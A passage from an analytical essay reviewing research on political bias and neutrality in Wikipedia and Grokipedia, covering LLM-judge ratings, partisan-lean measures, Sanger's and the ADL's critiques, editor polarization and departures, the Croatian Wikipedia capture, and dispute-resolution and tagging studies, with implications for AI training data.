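All four judges, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as biased more often than Wikipedia. But they disagreed so much about how often Wikipedia was biased that the average for it means little. The four gave identical ratings to only about 24 percent of the articles. AI developers who use a model to screen training text for neutrality would have the same problem, since they would reject about two thirds of these Wikipedia articles with Claude as the judge but only one in ten with DeepSeek.

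Vlahos and colleagues used experts' scores for each politician's party on nine dimensions, such as economic policy and support for immigration, to see which politicians each encyclopedia favoured. Wikipedia was more favourable to politicians whose parties supported LGBT equality and immigration, but the parties' economic positions made no detectable difference. Grokipedia was most favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties. It was also more favourable to those from parties committed to democratic norms, and less favourable to those from parties that supported LGBT equality or women's equality at work.

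The effects were smaller on Wikipedia than on Grokipedia. When a party's support for LGBT equality was one standard deviation higher, Wikipedia's rating was 0.08 points higher. When a party was one standard deviation further to the economic right, Grokipedia's rating was 0.22 points higher. The nine dimensions and differences between the judges together explained 6 percent of the variation in Wikipedia's ratings and 22 percent in Grokipedia's.

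No human checked the ratings. The judge models had also almost certainly been trained on Wikipedia, so they may rate writing as more neutral when it resembles Wikipedia's style. When Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition of neutrality from the instructions for 100 pairs, 86 percent of the ratings stayed the same. The definition therefore wasn't responsible for the result, but removing it couldn't undo what the models had learned in training. Length may also matter, as it did in the comparison with Britannica, because Grokipedia's articles are generally longer and Vlahos and colleagues didn't adjust for this.

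*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares biographies of 1,614 Democratic and Republican politicians, from Andrew Jackson to current members of Congress. For each sentence, a language model trained to classify political text estimated the probability that the author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. A biography's lean is the conservative probability minus the liberal one, averaged over its sentences.

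They then related lean to how the politicians had voted. For 1,022 of them they had a DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists calculate from votes in Congress and which runs from about −1 for the most liberal members to +1 for the most conservative. For each additional point on this scale, lean rose by 0.210 on Wikipedia and by 0.437 on Grokipedia. The gap between a liberal's biography and a conservative's was thus about twice as wide on Grokipedia. The difference between the two encyclopedias follows a simple formula:

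Grokipedia's lean − Wikipedia's lean = 0.067 + 0.227 × the politician's score

For a Republican at +0.5, Grokipedia's biography is 0.18 further to the right than Wikipedia's. For a Democrat at −0.5, it is about 0.05 further to the left. The two encyclopedias match at about −0.3, and the differences for Democrats on either side of that point roughly cancel out. This is why the average Democratic biography hardly differed between the two, while about nine in ten Republican ones were further to the right on Grokipedia. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum and doesn't favour a party. The formula shows both a stretch and a tilt to the right, because its constant term adds a rightward shift of 0.067 for every politician.

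The classifier can't distinguish describing a position from endorsing it. In one of Koch and Posztos's examples, both encyclopedias report that Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed a law against most abortions. Grokipedia's sentence begins by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier estimated the probability that the author supports conservatives at almost zero for Wikipedia's sentence and almost one for Grokipedia's. "Pro-life" is the movement's name for itself, so the phrase favors DeWine, but it also describes his position accurately.

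A plain list of conservative votes can raise a biography's score in the same way, so even a perfectly neutral encyclopedia would probably have a slope above zero, though nobody knows how far above. Wikipedia's 0.210 could be entirely description or could include some slant. Part of Grokipedia's larger slope may come from describing politicians' positions at greater length, but Koch and Posztos found the same doubling among the pairs of articles closest in length. They also counted phrases typical of Republican speeches in Congress, without using a language model, and found more of them in Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans than in Wikipedia's. They say people would have to label individual sentences to separate description from endorsement.

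Biographies may also show Wikipedia at its best. Johnson and colleagues point out that editors give articles on sitting members of Congress extra scrutiny under a special policy on living people. Articles on policy issues such as abortion law might be less neutral.

### The missing years after 2012

None of these studies tracks Wikipedia's slant from year to year. Rozado used a single copy from 2022, Vlahos and colleagues collected their articles on one day in March 2026, and Koch and Posztos compared two dates nine months apart. Their results can't extend Greenstein and Zhu's figures, which end in 2012, because each study measured something different. For example, a score based on partisan phrases and an average sentiment towards politicians have no common scale.

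Johnson and colleagues report that Suresh and colleagues (2024) found a similar decline in articles that editors consider controversial, but the only fall in partisan language they describe is the one during Wikipedia's first ten years. Since 2012, Wikipedia's political articles may have become more neutral, moved to the left or stayed where they were. Researchers could find out, because Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles. They would have to score the same articles in the same way for every year and update any list of partisan phrases as political language changed.

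### Sanger's case against due weight

Larry Sanger, who founded Wikipedia with Jimmy Wales, believes that it has moved far from neutrality, and he blames the neutrality rule as editors now understand it. His *Revive the original neutrality policy* quotes the version he drafted in January 2002, which required editors to represent all sides of a dispute fairly and not to "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct". Readers shouldn't be able to tell which side the editors are on. The current rule covers only "significant" views that "reliable" sources have published, and Sanger thinks these two words allow editors to decide many disputes before they write anything.

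Sanger argues that a text can be neutral only among a certain range of views. An encyclopedia of American politics can take the right to own a gun for granted and still be neutral about how far the law should limit it, but the same text would be slanted in an encyclopedia of British politics. Whoever chooses the range therefore decides much of the outcome, and Sanger says Wikipedia's editors have chosen globalist, academic, secular and progressive views. People with different worldviews also disagree about which sources to trust, so editors can't rule on reliability first and expect the result to be neutral.

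One of Sanger's many examples is the article "Yahweh", which describes an ancient deity in the terms of secular scholarship and, he says, ignores religious scholars who disagree. Another is the article on Donald Trump, which stated as fact that he had made many false and misleading statements. His supporters would deny this. Defenders of due weight can answer both examples by pointing to the balance of published sources. They have more trouble with the theory that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory. Sanger says editors either kept it out of articles or called it a conspiracy theory, even though mainstream scientists were discussing it seriously by 2021. If he is right, editors broke the current rule as well as the old one.

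His argument also shows a weakness in the method that Johnson and colleagues prefer. If reliable sources share a slant, an article that follows them will have the same slant, and comparing the article with its sources won't reveal it.

As a remedy, Sanger wants editors to attribute disputed claims to the people who make them and generally to give competing views equal space. Editors could write that astronomers consider the flat Earth theory pseudoscience, but they couldn't call it that in Wikipedia's own voice.

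Wikipedia's current policy, in a passage Sanger quotes, doesn't require articles to present every minority view or fringe theory as if it were as valid as mainstream scholarship. Johnson and colleagues add that the policy doesn't aim at abstract objectivity, and that editors judge the reliability of sources case by case, without a definitive list of approved publications. On this view, published sources are an imperfect standard, but people who disagree about politics can at least check an article against them.

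Sanger also has to set a limit. He accepts that an encyclopedia can't cover every crank's views, and when there are many competing opinions, he would sometimes allow space in proportion to how many people hold each one. Editors would still have to decide which views to exclude and whose numbers to count. Equal space would also mislead readers about some subjects. An article on vaccines would give a handful of dissenters as much room as the medical profession, and readers would depend on the words "majority" and "minority" to know which view was widely held.

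His proposal on attribution is easier to accept, because editors can write "most economists think" without changing how much space each view gets. A developer could put the same instruction in a model specification.

404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for 'Canvassing'* reports that editors later banned Sanger indefinitely for calling on his 91,000 followers on X to influence a discussion about his proposed group for increasing intellectual diversity on Wikipedia. Sanger called the process mob rule. The ban was for his conduct and doesn't affect whether his argument about the rule is right.

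### Banned editors and the text they leave behind

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, complains mainly about enforcement. In March 2025 it published *Editing for Hate*, which accused about 30 editors of working together to slant articles on Israel and Jewish history. Its follow-up, *Damage Done* (2026), argues that Wikipedia has since punished some of these editors but left their work in place.

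The ADL counts six editors banned from the topic and three banned from the whole site, and says nobody systematically reviewed what they had written. *ADL: Wikipedia fails to fix distortions on Israel, Hamas, and Oct. 7* (Israel National News, 2026) reports the ADL's finding that 91 percent of one banned editor's work was still live in six prominent articles, including "Hamas", "Gaza war" and "Zionism". Coordinated editing had fallen by about 95 percent, but the ADL identified 19 accounts that were still active, 11 of them new. At least two of the 19 had worked on each of 229 articles, and the new accounts had made the latest edit to roughly six in ten of those articles.

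The ADL's best evidence is about specific edits. The Yeshiva World's *ADL Says Anti-Israel Edits Remain Online Despite Bans On Editors Behind Them* (2026) describes the removal of about 24,400 characters from "Gaza war" in November 2023. The deleted text included forensic evidence of atrocities during the Hamas attack of October 7, and the article now refers only briefly to reported claims. Three days after the attack, an editor moved most of the "Hamas" article's material on human shields and human rights abuses to a separate article, "Criticism of Hamas". The original article was getting nearly a million views a day at the time, and the new one had far fewer readers.

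If Wikipedia decides that someone has edited in bad faith, it makes sense to check that person's earlier edits too. Similarly, a company that dismissed an annotator for slanted labels would be careless to train a model on those labels without rechecking them.

The 91 percent figure is less persuasive, because the ADL's published findings give no comparable figure for other experienced editors of the same articles. Much of what any editor adds is uncontroversial, such as a date or a citation, and would survive in a neutral article. The figure for latest edits has a similar weakness, since the latest edit may have changed only a comma. The ADL also has a stake in the dispute. When Wikipedia's arbitrators first disciplined some of the editors, the ADL said that several had led a campaign against it.

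Wikipedia's rules treat the editor and the text separately. Under the banning policy, a person banned from the site may not edit any page from any account. Johnson and colleagues say that an editor with a strong point of view doesn't necessarily break the neutrality rule, because the rule applies to what all the editors produce together. Text from a banned editor can therefore stay if the remaining editors accept it. The Wikimedia Foundation leaves such decisions to volunteers, as the ADL acknowledged in *Editing for Hate*.

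Wikipedia's defenders also point to its openness. The Signpost (2024), the editors' newspaper, responded to an earlier report of anti-Israel bias by noting that Wikipedia logs its edits, editorial discussions and administrators' actions. Anyone can therefore find the text missing from "Gaza war" and propose restoring it. But nobody is required to, and a volunteer who tried would have to check thousands of words against their sources and persuade the article's other editors.

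Johnson and colleagues warn that a deletion can look worse than it is, for example when editors have moved a controversy to its own article to cover it more fully. This may explain the change to the "Hamas" article. But most readers of the main article then saw less criticism than before, so the move still needs to be judged by due weight.

Others dispute how much the ADL's evidence proves. The Forward, an American Jewish newspaper, published an objection from a researcher whose work the ADL had cited in 2025. The research concerned about half a dozen editors of articles on the Holocaust in Poland, and the researcher said it couldn't support broad conclusions about antisemitism on Wikipedia. The researcher's former co-author replied that the ADL's report was accurate. From the opposite side, Tech for Palestine's *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* (2026) alleges twenty years of attacks on the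 encyclopedia. Both sides may complain about an article that clearly favours one of them, so their complaints don't show that the articles are neutral. To judge that, someone would have to compare each disputed passage with the published sources.

The ADL wants the Wikimedia Foundation to verify the identities of people who edit sensitive subjects and to end anonymous editing. Verification would make it harder for one person to run several accounts, but it could drive away volunteers who fear retaliation. Their fear has some basis, since The Forward has reported that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, planned to "identify and target" Wikipedia editors.

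## Does it matter who the editors are and who leaves?

Wikipedia articles on American politics tend to be better when their editors come from both sides, though the researchers who found this measured quality, not neutrality. Wikipedia's drift towards moderate language came mostly from slanted editors contributing less, and only slightly from editors changing how they wrote. Editors' departures helped turn English Wikipedia articles against pseudoscience, but also left a far-right group in control of the Croatian Wikipedia.

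### Inferring politics from edits

Wikipedia doesn't ask its editors how they vote, so *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2019) inferred the politics of 605,359 editors from the subjects they wrote about. The study took every edit to the English Wikipedia up to December 2016 and used the site's own categories to sort about 21,000 political articles into liberal and conservative. An article counted as conservative if it came under "Conservatism in the United States" or one of its subcategories.

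An editor's score depends on where their text went, measured in bytes (roughly, characters). If an editor added *K* bytes to political articles, and *X* of these went to conservative ones, the estimated conservative share is

*p* = (*X* + *a*) ÷ (*K* + *a* + *b*)

The constants *a* and *b* keep the scores of people who wrote little near the middle. Shi and colleagues then rescaled *p* to run from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative). Suppose both constants are 5,000. An editor who adds 10,000 bytes to conservative articles and none to liberal ones has a *p* of 0.75, which becomes a score of +0.5. An editor who only adds 20 bytes while fixing a typo in a conservative article scores about +0.002.

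An article's polarization is the variance of its editors' scores, or the average squared distance from their mean. Two editors at −0.5 and two at +0.5 have a variance of 0.25. Four editors at +0.5 have a variance of zero, and so do four moderates at zero. The measure therefore identifies teams that contain opponents, which Greenstein and Zhu's earlier measure of how widely edits were spread couldn't do.

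The scores can mislead because people also write about politicians they dislike. A liberal who spends years adding criticism to the article on Rush Limbaugh, the conservative radio host, will score as a conservative. Shi and colleagues checked the scores by surveying editors. The scores correlated at 0.35 with party among the 28 Americans they could compare, and at 0.25 with self-described ideology among 41. The scores therefore contain some information about editors' politics, but they are a poor guide to any one person's views.

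### How much better are the mixed teams' articles?

Shi and colleagues rated articles' quality with a program that Wikimedia staff had trained on articles graded by editors. It predicts one of six grades, from "Stub" to "Featured article", and is right 63 percent of the time and within one grade 91 percent.

A rise of one standard deviation in polarization raised the odds that a political article would have a higher grade by about 15 percent. For articles on social issues and science, the increase was 3 or 4 percent. The paper's headline figures are much larger because they are for a one-unit rise, which multiplied the odds by about 19 for political articles and about 2 for the other two subjects. No article could have had such a rise, because the highest polarization of any article was 0.822, according to the paper's supplement. The standard deviation was only 0.048, so the 15 percent figure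 comes from raising 19 to the power of 0.048, which gives about 1.15.

The supplement also gives the average polarization of the teams behind each grade of article.

| Grade | Politics | Social issues | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stub | 0.042 | 0.066 | 0.060 |
| Start | 0.061 | 0.067 | 0.068 |
| C | 0.084 | 0.078 | 0.077 |
| B | 0.102 | 0.087 | 0.083 |
| Good article | 0.097 | 0.084 | 0.077 |
| Featured article | 0.102 | 0.093 | 0.090 |

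In politics, the whole increase comes between stubs and B-class articles, so having opponents on the team distinguishes developed articles from thin ones but does little to distinguish the best from the good. Some of the pattern must come from team size, since a page with one editor has zero variance by definition. Shi and colleagues controlled for the number of editors, the number of edits and the article's length, which should remove much of this effect.

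Shi and colleagues also found lower quality where a team leaned to one side on average, but this finding is less secure. When they recalculated the scores to give less weight to articles that attract both sides, such as "Ronald Reagan", the benefit of polarization remained but lopsided teams were no longer linked to lower quality.

None of this shows that mixed teams write more neutral articles. An article on a voter identification law can be long and well organised, with forty references and a full history of the court cases, and still give the law's opponents most of the space. The program that grades articles wasn't built to detect that imbalance. Two editors who disagree will also make an article fuller if each adds a section, whether or not the result is fair. Annotators can only enter a number, so they can't improve a label by adding material to it.

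### Longer arguments about fewer subjects

Shi and colleagues analysed 205,744 discussion pages, which suggest how mixed teams might produce better articles. Polarized teams argued at greater length. Compared with the least polarized third of teams, the most polarized third covered a range of topics about 6 percent narrower but used a vocabulary 23 percent more varied. Shi and colleagues interpret this as a debate over how to describe a few contested points.

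Polarized teams were also slightly more polite, according to a program that detects harassment, and they appealed more often to Wikipedia's policies. The two policies editors cited most were the neutral point of view and the ban on original research. The correlation between a team's polarization and its mentions of either policy is weak, at about 0.1, but it fits the idea that opponents need a common rule when they can't persuade each other.

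In survey answers, one editor described a dispute over the word "refugee" that ended when someone made legal arguments that would have convinced an impartial observer. Another recalled an intense conflict over an article on homosexuality and admitted that it had made the article better. Arguments were more bitter, and often ended in a ban, when a lone editor tried to correct an article that a like-minded group maintained.

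Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they observed people who chose to work with political opponents, and that such people may be unusually patient or devoted to the subject. Randomly assigned teams of opponents might do no better than other teams. They reply that partisans have little choice about whom they work with, because Wikipedia has only one article on each subject and no rival reaches as many readers. Someone who wants to change what the public reads about climate change has to deal with the editors already there. But that person can still give up and leave the team.

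This limit matters to AI developers because hiring equal numbers of conservatives and liberals means assigning people to teams. Paid annotators would also have different motives from Wikipedia editors. Shi and colleagues suggest that partisans do much of the work on contested articles because neutral people have less reason to bother. They mention that the leading editor of Hillary Clinton's article estimated spending 15 hours a week protecting it from vandals. Pay gives annotators a reason to take part whatever their politics, but it doesn't particularly encourage them to argue.

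### Do editors seek out the other side?

Greenstein and colleagues measured editors' politics by the words they added or removed. They scored each article on US politics before and after every edit, using the same index of partisan phrases as the earlier Wikipedia studies, and defined an editor's slant as the average change from their edits. They classed an editor as Republican if those edits, on average, moved articles towards Republican vocabulary.

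By this measure, 92.6 percent of the 2.9 million contributors had no slant, often because they had made one small edit. The slanted minority were much more active. Greenstein and colleagues report that slanted contributors were on average 8 percent more likely to work on text with the opposite slant than on text that shared their slant. Most topics followed this pattern, including foreign policy, government and gun control. On tax, energy and homeland security, both parties' editors tended to work on text that shared their slant.

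This seems to conflict with the assumption by Shi and colleagues that editors mostly work on their own side's subjects. Both could be true, since a conservative might choose the article on Ronald Reagan and then rewrite its most liberal paragraphs. However, the way Greenstein and colleagues define slant may create some of editors' apparent attraction to articles with the opposite slant.

Suppose an article contains one listed phrase, worth +0.3, and the next editor adds another that is equally likely to be worth +0.3 or −0.3. The article's score either stays at +0.3 or falls to zero, so the average change is −0.15. An even-handed editor will therefore look like a Democrat on a Republican-leaning article, and vice versa. A vandal who deletes the whole text of a Democratic-leaning article will also look like a Republican.

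If this were happening, the effect should be strongest among people who made only one edit, because they have no other edits to average it out. The association was ten times as strong among one-time contributors as among the most active tenth. One-time contributors may really be more combative, but the artefact would produce the same result.

Greenstein and colleagues tested other explanations for the pattern. It persisted when they used only each person's first edit to an article, so edit wars can't be the whole cause. They also traced anonymous editors to their counties and found that those from counties with more Republican voters added slightly more Republican language, but this relationship explained only about one ten-thousandth of the variation between editors.

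### Did individuals change, or did the mix of people change?

Writing on Wikipedia can become more moderate on average because the same people write differently or because different people write. In their working paper, Greenstein and colleagues emphasised the first explanation. They divided each contributor's time on Wikipedia into two halves and found that about three quarters of those who had leaned towards either party in the first half were neutral in the second. They also found that editors moderated their writing faster if they had worked on very slanted articles.

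Individual editors changed little, though. An editor's yearly bias fell by about 0.0002 with each additional year on the site, which is less than 1 percent of the standard deviation. At the rates the researchers observed, an extremely Democratic editor would need 10 years to have a 50 percent chance of becoming neutral, and an extremely Republican editor would need 11. The comparison of halves exaggerates individual change, because a person who counts as Republican because of one phrase will probably look neutral as soon as they edit something else.

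*Ideology and Composition Among an Online Crowd* (2021), the published version of the research, reverses the emphasis. Changes in who took part account for 80 to 90 percent of the moderation in content, as biased contributors contributed less over time, and the rest comes from individuals who moderated their own contributions. Meeting extreme contributors from the other side seems to have played an important part in both.

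The working paper had concluded that entry and exit did not explain the change. But it compared the average slant of people who joined in different years, which can't show who left. Another result in the same paper already pointed towards the later conclusion. Across all contributors, bias was lower by 0.0009 for each year of experience, but when Greenstein and colleagues compared each person only with their own earlier edits, the fall was 0.0002. Roughly three quarters of the difference was therefore between people who stayed and people who didn't. That part disappeared once the researchers allowed for how many edits each person had made, which suggests that heavy contributors were less slanted from the beginning.

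The published paper cautiously advises managers who want content "from all sides" to let the most biased contributors go, provided that more moderate people can replace them. A site that took this advice would probably lower its measured slant, but the finding on mixed teams suggests that it might also lose the people whose arguments make articles fuller. The advice also works only if both sides lose their extremists at a similar rate. If one side's extremists leave and the other's stay, the text will move towards the views of those who stayed.

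### How departures changed the meaning of neutrality

English Wikipedia's treatment of fringe views (those far outside mainstream scholarship) seems to have changed because more editors left from one side than the other. A political scientist took the openings of 63 articles on subjects linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or extremism, as they stood at the end of each year from 2001 to 2020, and sorted each version into one of five categories.

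| Category | Treatment of the fringe view in the opening |
|---|---|
| Normalising | Presents it without criticism |
| Teaching the controversy | Reports it as one side of a live dispute |
| False balance | Stresses the critics' expertise but lets supporters answer |
| Identifying the fringe | Says that the scientific consensus is against it, with some space for supporters |
| Debunking | States the critics' position as fact and gives supporters no space |

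The articles only moved down this list over the years. The early article on homeopathy presented the views of both advocates and critics. By 2020 its first line described homeopathy as pseudoscientific. Editors who had thought it improper for Wikipedia to say this in its own voice had either changed their minds or left.

The process started from an ambiguity in the neutrality rule, which required editors to represent views fairly but didn't specify when they could state a disputed point as fact. Editors split into two camps. The anti-fringe camp wanted to rely on scientific studies and reputable newspapers and to call falsehoods false. The pro-fringe camp wanted to use a wider range of sources and to attribute every claim to whoever made it. On the homeopathy article, pro-fringe editors questioned the use of *The New York Times* and wanted to present sceptical studies as opinion.

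The anti-fringe camp won important early disputes. Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, an elected panel of volunteers that rules mainly on editors' conduct, heard cases on climate change in 2005 and pseudoscience in 2006. It sanctioned mostly prolific pro-fringe editors, but also some of their opponents. Between 2005 and 2008, experienced editors wrote guidelines on reliable sources, fringe theories and medical claims, which gave the anti-fringe camp more rules to cite.

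Each dispute a side won made the next one easier to win. Numbers helped because Wikipedia limits how often one person may undo other people's changes to an article. If three editors want a sentence out and one wants it in, the three can take turns removing it, while the one restoring it soon breaks the limit. Experience also helped, because long-serving editors know the procedures and are more likely to become administrators, the volunteers who can block accounts and lock pages.

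Some of the losers kept fighting until administrators banned them, some left or edited less, and some accepted the new reading. To check whether this happened across the site, the researcher followed people who had voted in hotly contested community votes on fringe topics. Those who had voted for the pro-fringe position later disappeared at a higher rate than those who had voted against it. A simple count understates the loss, because many of the pro-fringe editors who left had been highly prolific, unlike many of the anti-fringe editors who left.

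Departures have a large effect on Wikipedia because major changes need consensus. A determined minority can block a new rule for years, but only while its members stay to object. For example, editors had long argued about unreliable newspapers without banning any. In 2017, after many of those who had blocked earlier attempts had left, editors voted to stop using the *Daily Mail* as a source for facts.

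Other explanations fit less well. The articles had already been changing for a decade when Donald Trump's election and the alarm over fake news came in 2016. New editors with different opinions probably didn't cause the change either, since newcomers had to learn the existing editors' reading of the rules or run into trouble. Many of the veterans voted the same way year after year, so a general change of opinion seems unlikely.

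### Did Wikipedia lose falsehood or dissent?

On one reading, the procedure worked as it should. People who wanted an encyclopedia to treat homeopathy as an open question lost because the evidence was against them, and articles became more accurate after they left. On the other, one camp gained control of the rules and used them to exhaust its opponents. Sanger makes a similar complaint, as did many of the editors who left, who described their opponents as a cabal. But people who lose repeatedly tend to say this whether or not the process was fair.

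The 63 articles don't show which of the two readings is right. The researcher chose subjects where one view was already on the fringe, so the sample provides little evidence about ordinary disagreements over tax or voter identification. The pro-fringe camp, as described, includes editors who were more supportive of conservatism along with those who favoured conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. Losing editors who believe in homeopathy is quite different from losing editors who believe in lower taxes, and putting both in one camp makes the first loss look like evidence about the second.

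Two tests could help show whether the process removed falsehood or dissent. If it removed falsehood, articles should have become firmer on questions that evidence can settle, such as whether homeopathic remedies work, and stayed cautious on questions of value, such as whether the state should restrict abortion. If it removed dissent, they should have become firmer on both. Researchers could also show people from each party the passages that departing editors had defended, without saying who wrote them, and ask whether the cited sources supported the text. If they said yes for a large share of the passages, Wikipedia lost supported claims as well as false ones.

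Another test is whether editors enforce the rules evenly. Some pro-fringe editors adapted by applying the new standards to the other side, for instance by insisting that Wikipedia state as plain fact a *New York Times* report critical of a left-leaning politician. If such edits survive as often as similar edits about conservatives, editors are applying the same rule to both sides. Researchers could also check whether editors from both camps received similar penalties for similar conduct.

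I expect the answer to differ by subject. Developers face the same problem on a smaller scale. If a company stops using annotators who often disagree with the majority, agreement in its data will rise just as much whether those annotators were careless or the majority shares a slant.

### How a small group captured the Croatian Wikipedia

The Croatian Wikipedia had the same core rules as the English one, but there the people defending mainstream history lost. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) reports that a small group of administrators controlled the site from at least 2011 until 2020 and introduced far-right bias and disinformation. They and their allies undid objecting editors' changes and blocked or banned the editors.

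An assessment for the Wikimedia Foundation traced the problem to the site having few editors, who were too similar to one another (The Signpost, 2021). This allowed an editor called Kubura to take over the site's administration with the help of followers and sockpuppets, extra accounts that one person runs while pretending to be several people.

A large community is harder for a few people to control. On the English Wikipedia, a candidate for administrator generally needs the support of 75 percent of those who vote. If only 20 people vote, six opponents can defeat any candidate, and one person with five sockpuppets can cast all six votes. The same person would make little difference among several hundred voters. English Wikipedia also has about a thousand administrators, so a small group can't easily control who gets blocked.

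Once a group controls which accounts are blocked, the consensus rule favours that group, because each objector who is blocked or gives up makes agreement among the rest easier to reach. The remaining editors can then cite the neutrality rule and point to a real consensus that exists only because the objectors are gone.

Small size alone doesn't explain the takeover, because the closely related Serbian Wikipedia did not fail in the same way. Kharazian and colleagues interviewed Wikipedians to find out why. In their review of the research, *Croatian takeover was enabled by "lack of bureaucratic openness"*, Bri and Bayer (2024) stress that the Croatian site's bureaucracy wasn't open enough and that the site had too few rules to restrain administrators. Both weaknesses concern power over other editors, which a rule about article content doesn't limit.

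The Croatian and English cases would have looked alike to the editors involved, since in both one camp won, its opponents left and the remaining editors agreed on what neutrality required. Only a comparison with sources outside the community shows the difference. English Wikipedia's articles on homeopathy moved towards the scientific literature, while Croatian articles gave credence to pseudohistory. Outsiders could also compare the Croatian articles with the neighbouring Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions. The assessment recommended that Croatian editors keep rebuilding their local governance and ask the wider Wikimedia movement for oversight when they needed it.

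## Does open dispute make articles more neutral?

Open dispute probably makes the wording of articles a little more neutral, but researchers haven't shown that it makes the balance of views fairer. It also often fails to produce a decision. Between 2011 and 2017, about a third of the disputes that English Wikipedia editors formally put to the wider community ended without one.

### One disputed sentence

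Suppose an editor called Alice, citing a newspaper column, adds this to the article on a state's voter identification law: "Legislators passed the law to keep minority voters from the polls." Almost anyone can make such an edit, and under Wikipedia's consensus policy it counts as accepted until somebody disputes or reverts it. The article's history keeps the text from before and after the edit, along with any explanation Alice gave.

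Another editor, Bob, reverts the change (restores the earlier text) and explains that a column only shows its author's opinion. The sentence normally stays out unless Alice wins agreement to include it. Editors call this routine "bold, revert, discuss". In Wikipedia's early years, editors usually proposed a change before making it, according to Cho, Zachry and McDonald in *Towards Insider Summarization for Mediation Instead of Moderation* (2025).

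Alice should then try a compromise, such as attributing the claim to the law's opponents. If someone reverts that too, the argument moves to the article's talk page, where anyone can join in. Arguments should rest on sources, policy and common sense, and editors usually disregard "I just don't like it". Alice might cite a court ruling on the legislators' motives, and Bob might reply that a higher court overturned it. The thread stays public, so later editors can read why the sentence was included or left out.

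If only two editors are in a dispute, they can ask a third for an opinion. Larger groups can go to the dispute resolution noticeboard, a public page where volunteer moderators suggest compromises. Editors don't have to accept the opinion or the compromise. Of the 2,520 cases brought to the noticeboard up to mid-2020, 85 percent closed without a result, partly because volunteers reject cases if the editors haven't tried other steps first.

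A request for comment brings in the wider community. Any editor can open one by posting a neutral question on the talk page, such as "Should the article describe the legislators' motives?" A bot lists the question, alerts randomly selected volunteers and removes the notice after 30 days unless someone renews it.

An editor who took no part in the discussion can then close it. Closers are mostly experienced, but few requests require an administrator. According to Wikipedia's advice on closing discussions, closers usually state whether there is a consensus for the proposal, a consensus against it, or no consensus, and explain why in a few sentences. Their statement stays with the thread. If they find no consensus, the article usually keeps the text it had before the dispute, so Alice's sentence stays out. Contentious statements about living people are an exception. If the sentence had accused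 the bill's sponsor by name, editors would often remove it for lack of consensus, even after years in the article.

Administrators and the Arbitration Committee deal with editors' conduct. An administrator can block Alice for repeatedly restoring the sentence or using several accounts, but can't rule on whether legislators had that motive. The committee's decisions are binding, but it doesn't settle content disputes either. Researchers who coded more than 250 of its opinions found that it ignored what the users disagreed about and looked at their conduct. Alice could therefore be right about the law and still be banned, and the remaining editors would decide what to do with the sentence.

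The committee may not judge conduct evenly. *Cancelling Disputes*, an Oxford Law Faculty summary of research on the committee's decisions, describes it as giving great weight to each person's position in the community. If so, a well-connected editor has an advantage over a newcomer who behaved the same way.

### How consensus differs from a vote

Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, the quality of an argument matters more than how many people hold it. Suppose 12 editors want Alice's sentence in the article and eight don't. The sentence would win a vote, but the editor who closes the discussion could still rule against it if most of the 12 only wrote "support" while the eight showed that no reliable source treats the motive as established.

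Closers also have a practical reason to distrust vote counts, which one person can inflate by using several accounts or recruiting friends from elsewhere. Editors still hold polls in about half of requests for comment. Most of these polls go strongly one way, so weighing the arguments would probably have led to the same result as counting votes. The choice of method matters most in close disputes, where the closer also has the most discretion.

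Sanger, in *On genuine neutrality versus enforced consensus*, objects that editors use an earlier "consensus" to silence views they dislike. In his example, editors cited one in 2025 when they refused to add updated intelligence findings to an article's opening. He would make compromise the immediate goal, so that discussions no longer end with a declared winner. The current policy already describes consensus as a process of compromise and allows editors to reopen a question when circumstances change, so Sanger's complaint is strongest against editors who treat an old decision as final. But compromise could let someone with a badly sourced claim get half of it into the article just by refusing to give up.

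### Articles improved after editors tagged them

Editors can mark an article with a banner that begins "The neutrality of this article is disputed" and directs readers to the talk page. *Mind Your POV* (Pavalanathan, Han and Eisenstein, 2018) tested whether the language of articles became less biased after editors added this banner. It measured bias by the number of words that express an attitude, not by the partisan vocabulary that Greenstein and Zhu counted.

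The study started with 7,464 articles that were on Wikipedia's list of neutrality disputes in early 2013. The main analysis used the 1,763 that had at least 40 revisions after being tagged, minus 47 that the tagger soon edited again, because the tagger might have been planning to clean those up anyway.

Their method, an interrupted time series, compares the trend before an event with the trend after it. For each of ten word lists, they fitted

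share of words on the list = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃TX

where T measures time in revisions and X is 0 before the tag and 1 after it. The coefficient β₁ is the trend before the tag, β₂ is any sudden jump, and β₃ is the change in trend. Because the banner stays up, they expected a gradual improvement and so looked at β₃. If listed words make up a steady 2 percent of an article before the tag and their share then falls by 0.003 percentage points with each revision, it will be 1.88 percent after 40 revisions, a fall of 6 percent.

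A separate analysis covered 4,378 editors whose text someone had corrected for neutrality. It compared each editor's writing across all of Wikipedia in up to 40 edits before the correction and 40 after.

| Word list | Examples | Articles, 40 revisions after the tag | Editors, after a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's "words to watch" | fortunately, notable | −5.4% | No clear change |
| Hedges | apparent, seems | −3.9% | No clear change |
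| Assertive verbs | allege, verify | −6.1% | No clear change |
| Positive words | achieve, inspire | −7.7% | −7.0% |
| Negative words | criticize, foolish | −4.6% | −13.5% |
| Factive verbs, which presuppose a fact | regret, amuse | No clear change | No clear change |
| Implicative verbs, which imply an outcome | avoid, hesitate | −3.8% | No clear change |
| Reporting verbs | praise, dispute | −1.9% | No clear change |
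| Strongly subjective words | celebrate, dishonor | −8.7% | −9.0% |
| Weakly subjective words | widely, unstable | −3.0% | −5.6% |

Words from nine of the ten lists became less common in tagged articles, though the changes were small. Pavalanathan and colleagues conclude that tagging works, but they didn't compare tagged articles with similar untagged ones. Editors are likely to tag an article when its language is unusually bad, for example just after someone has added a page of praise for a politician. Other editors might have removed the praise without a tag. The researchers say that articles don't necessarily need a tag to improve.

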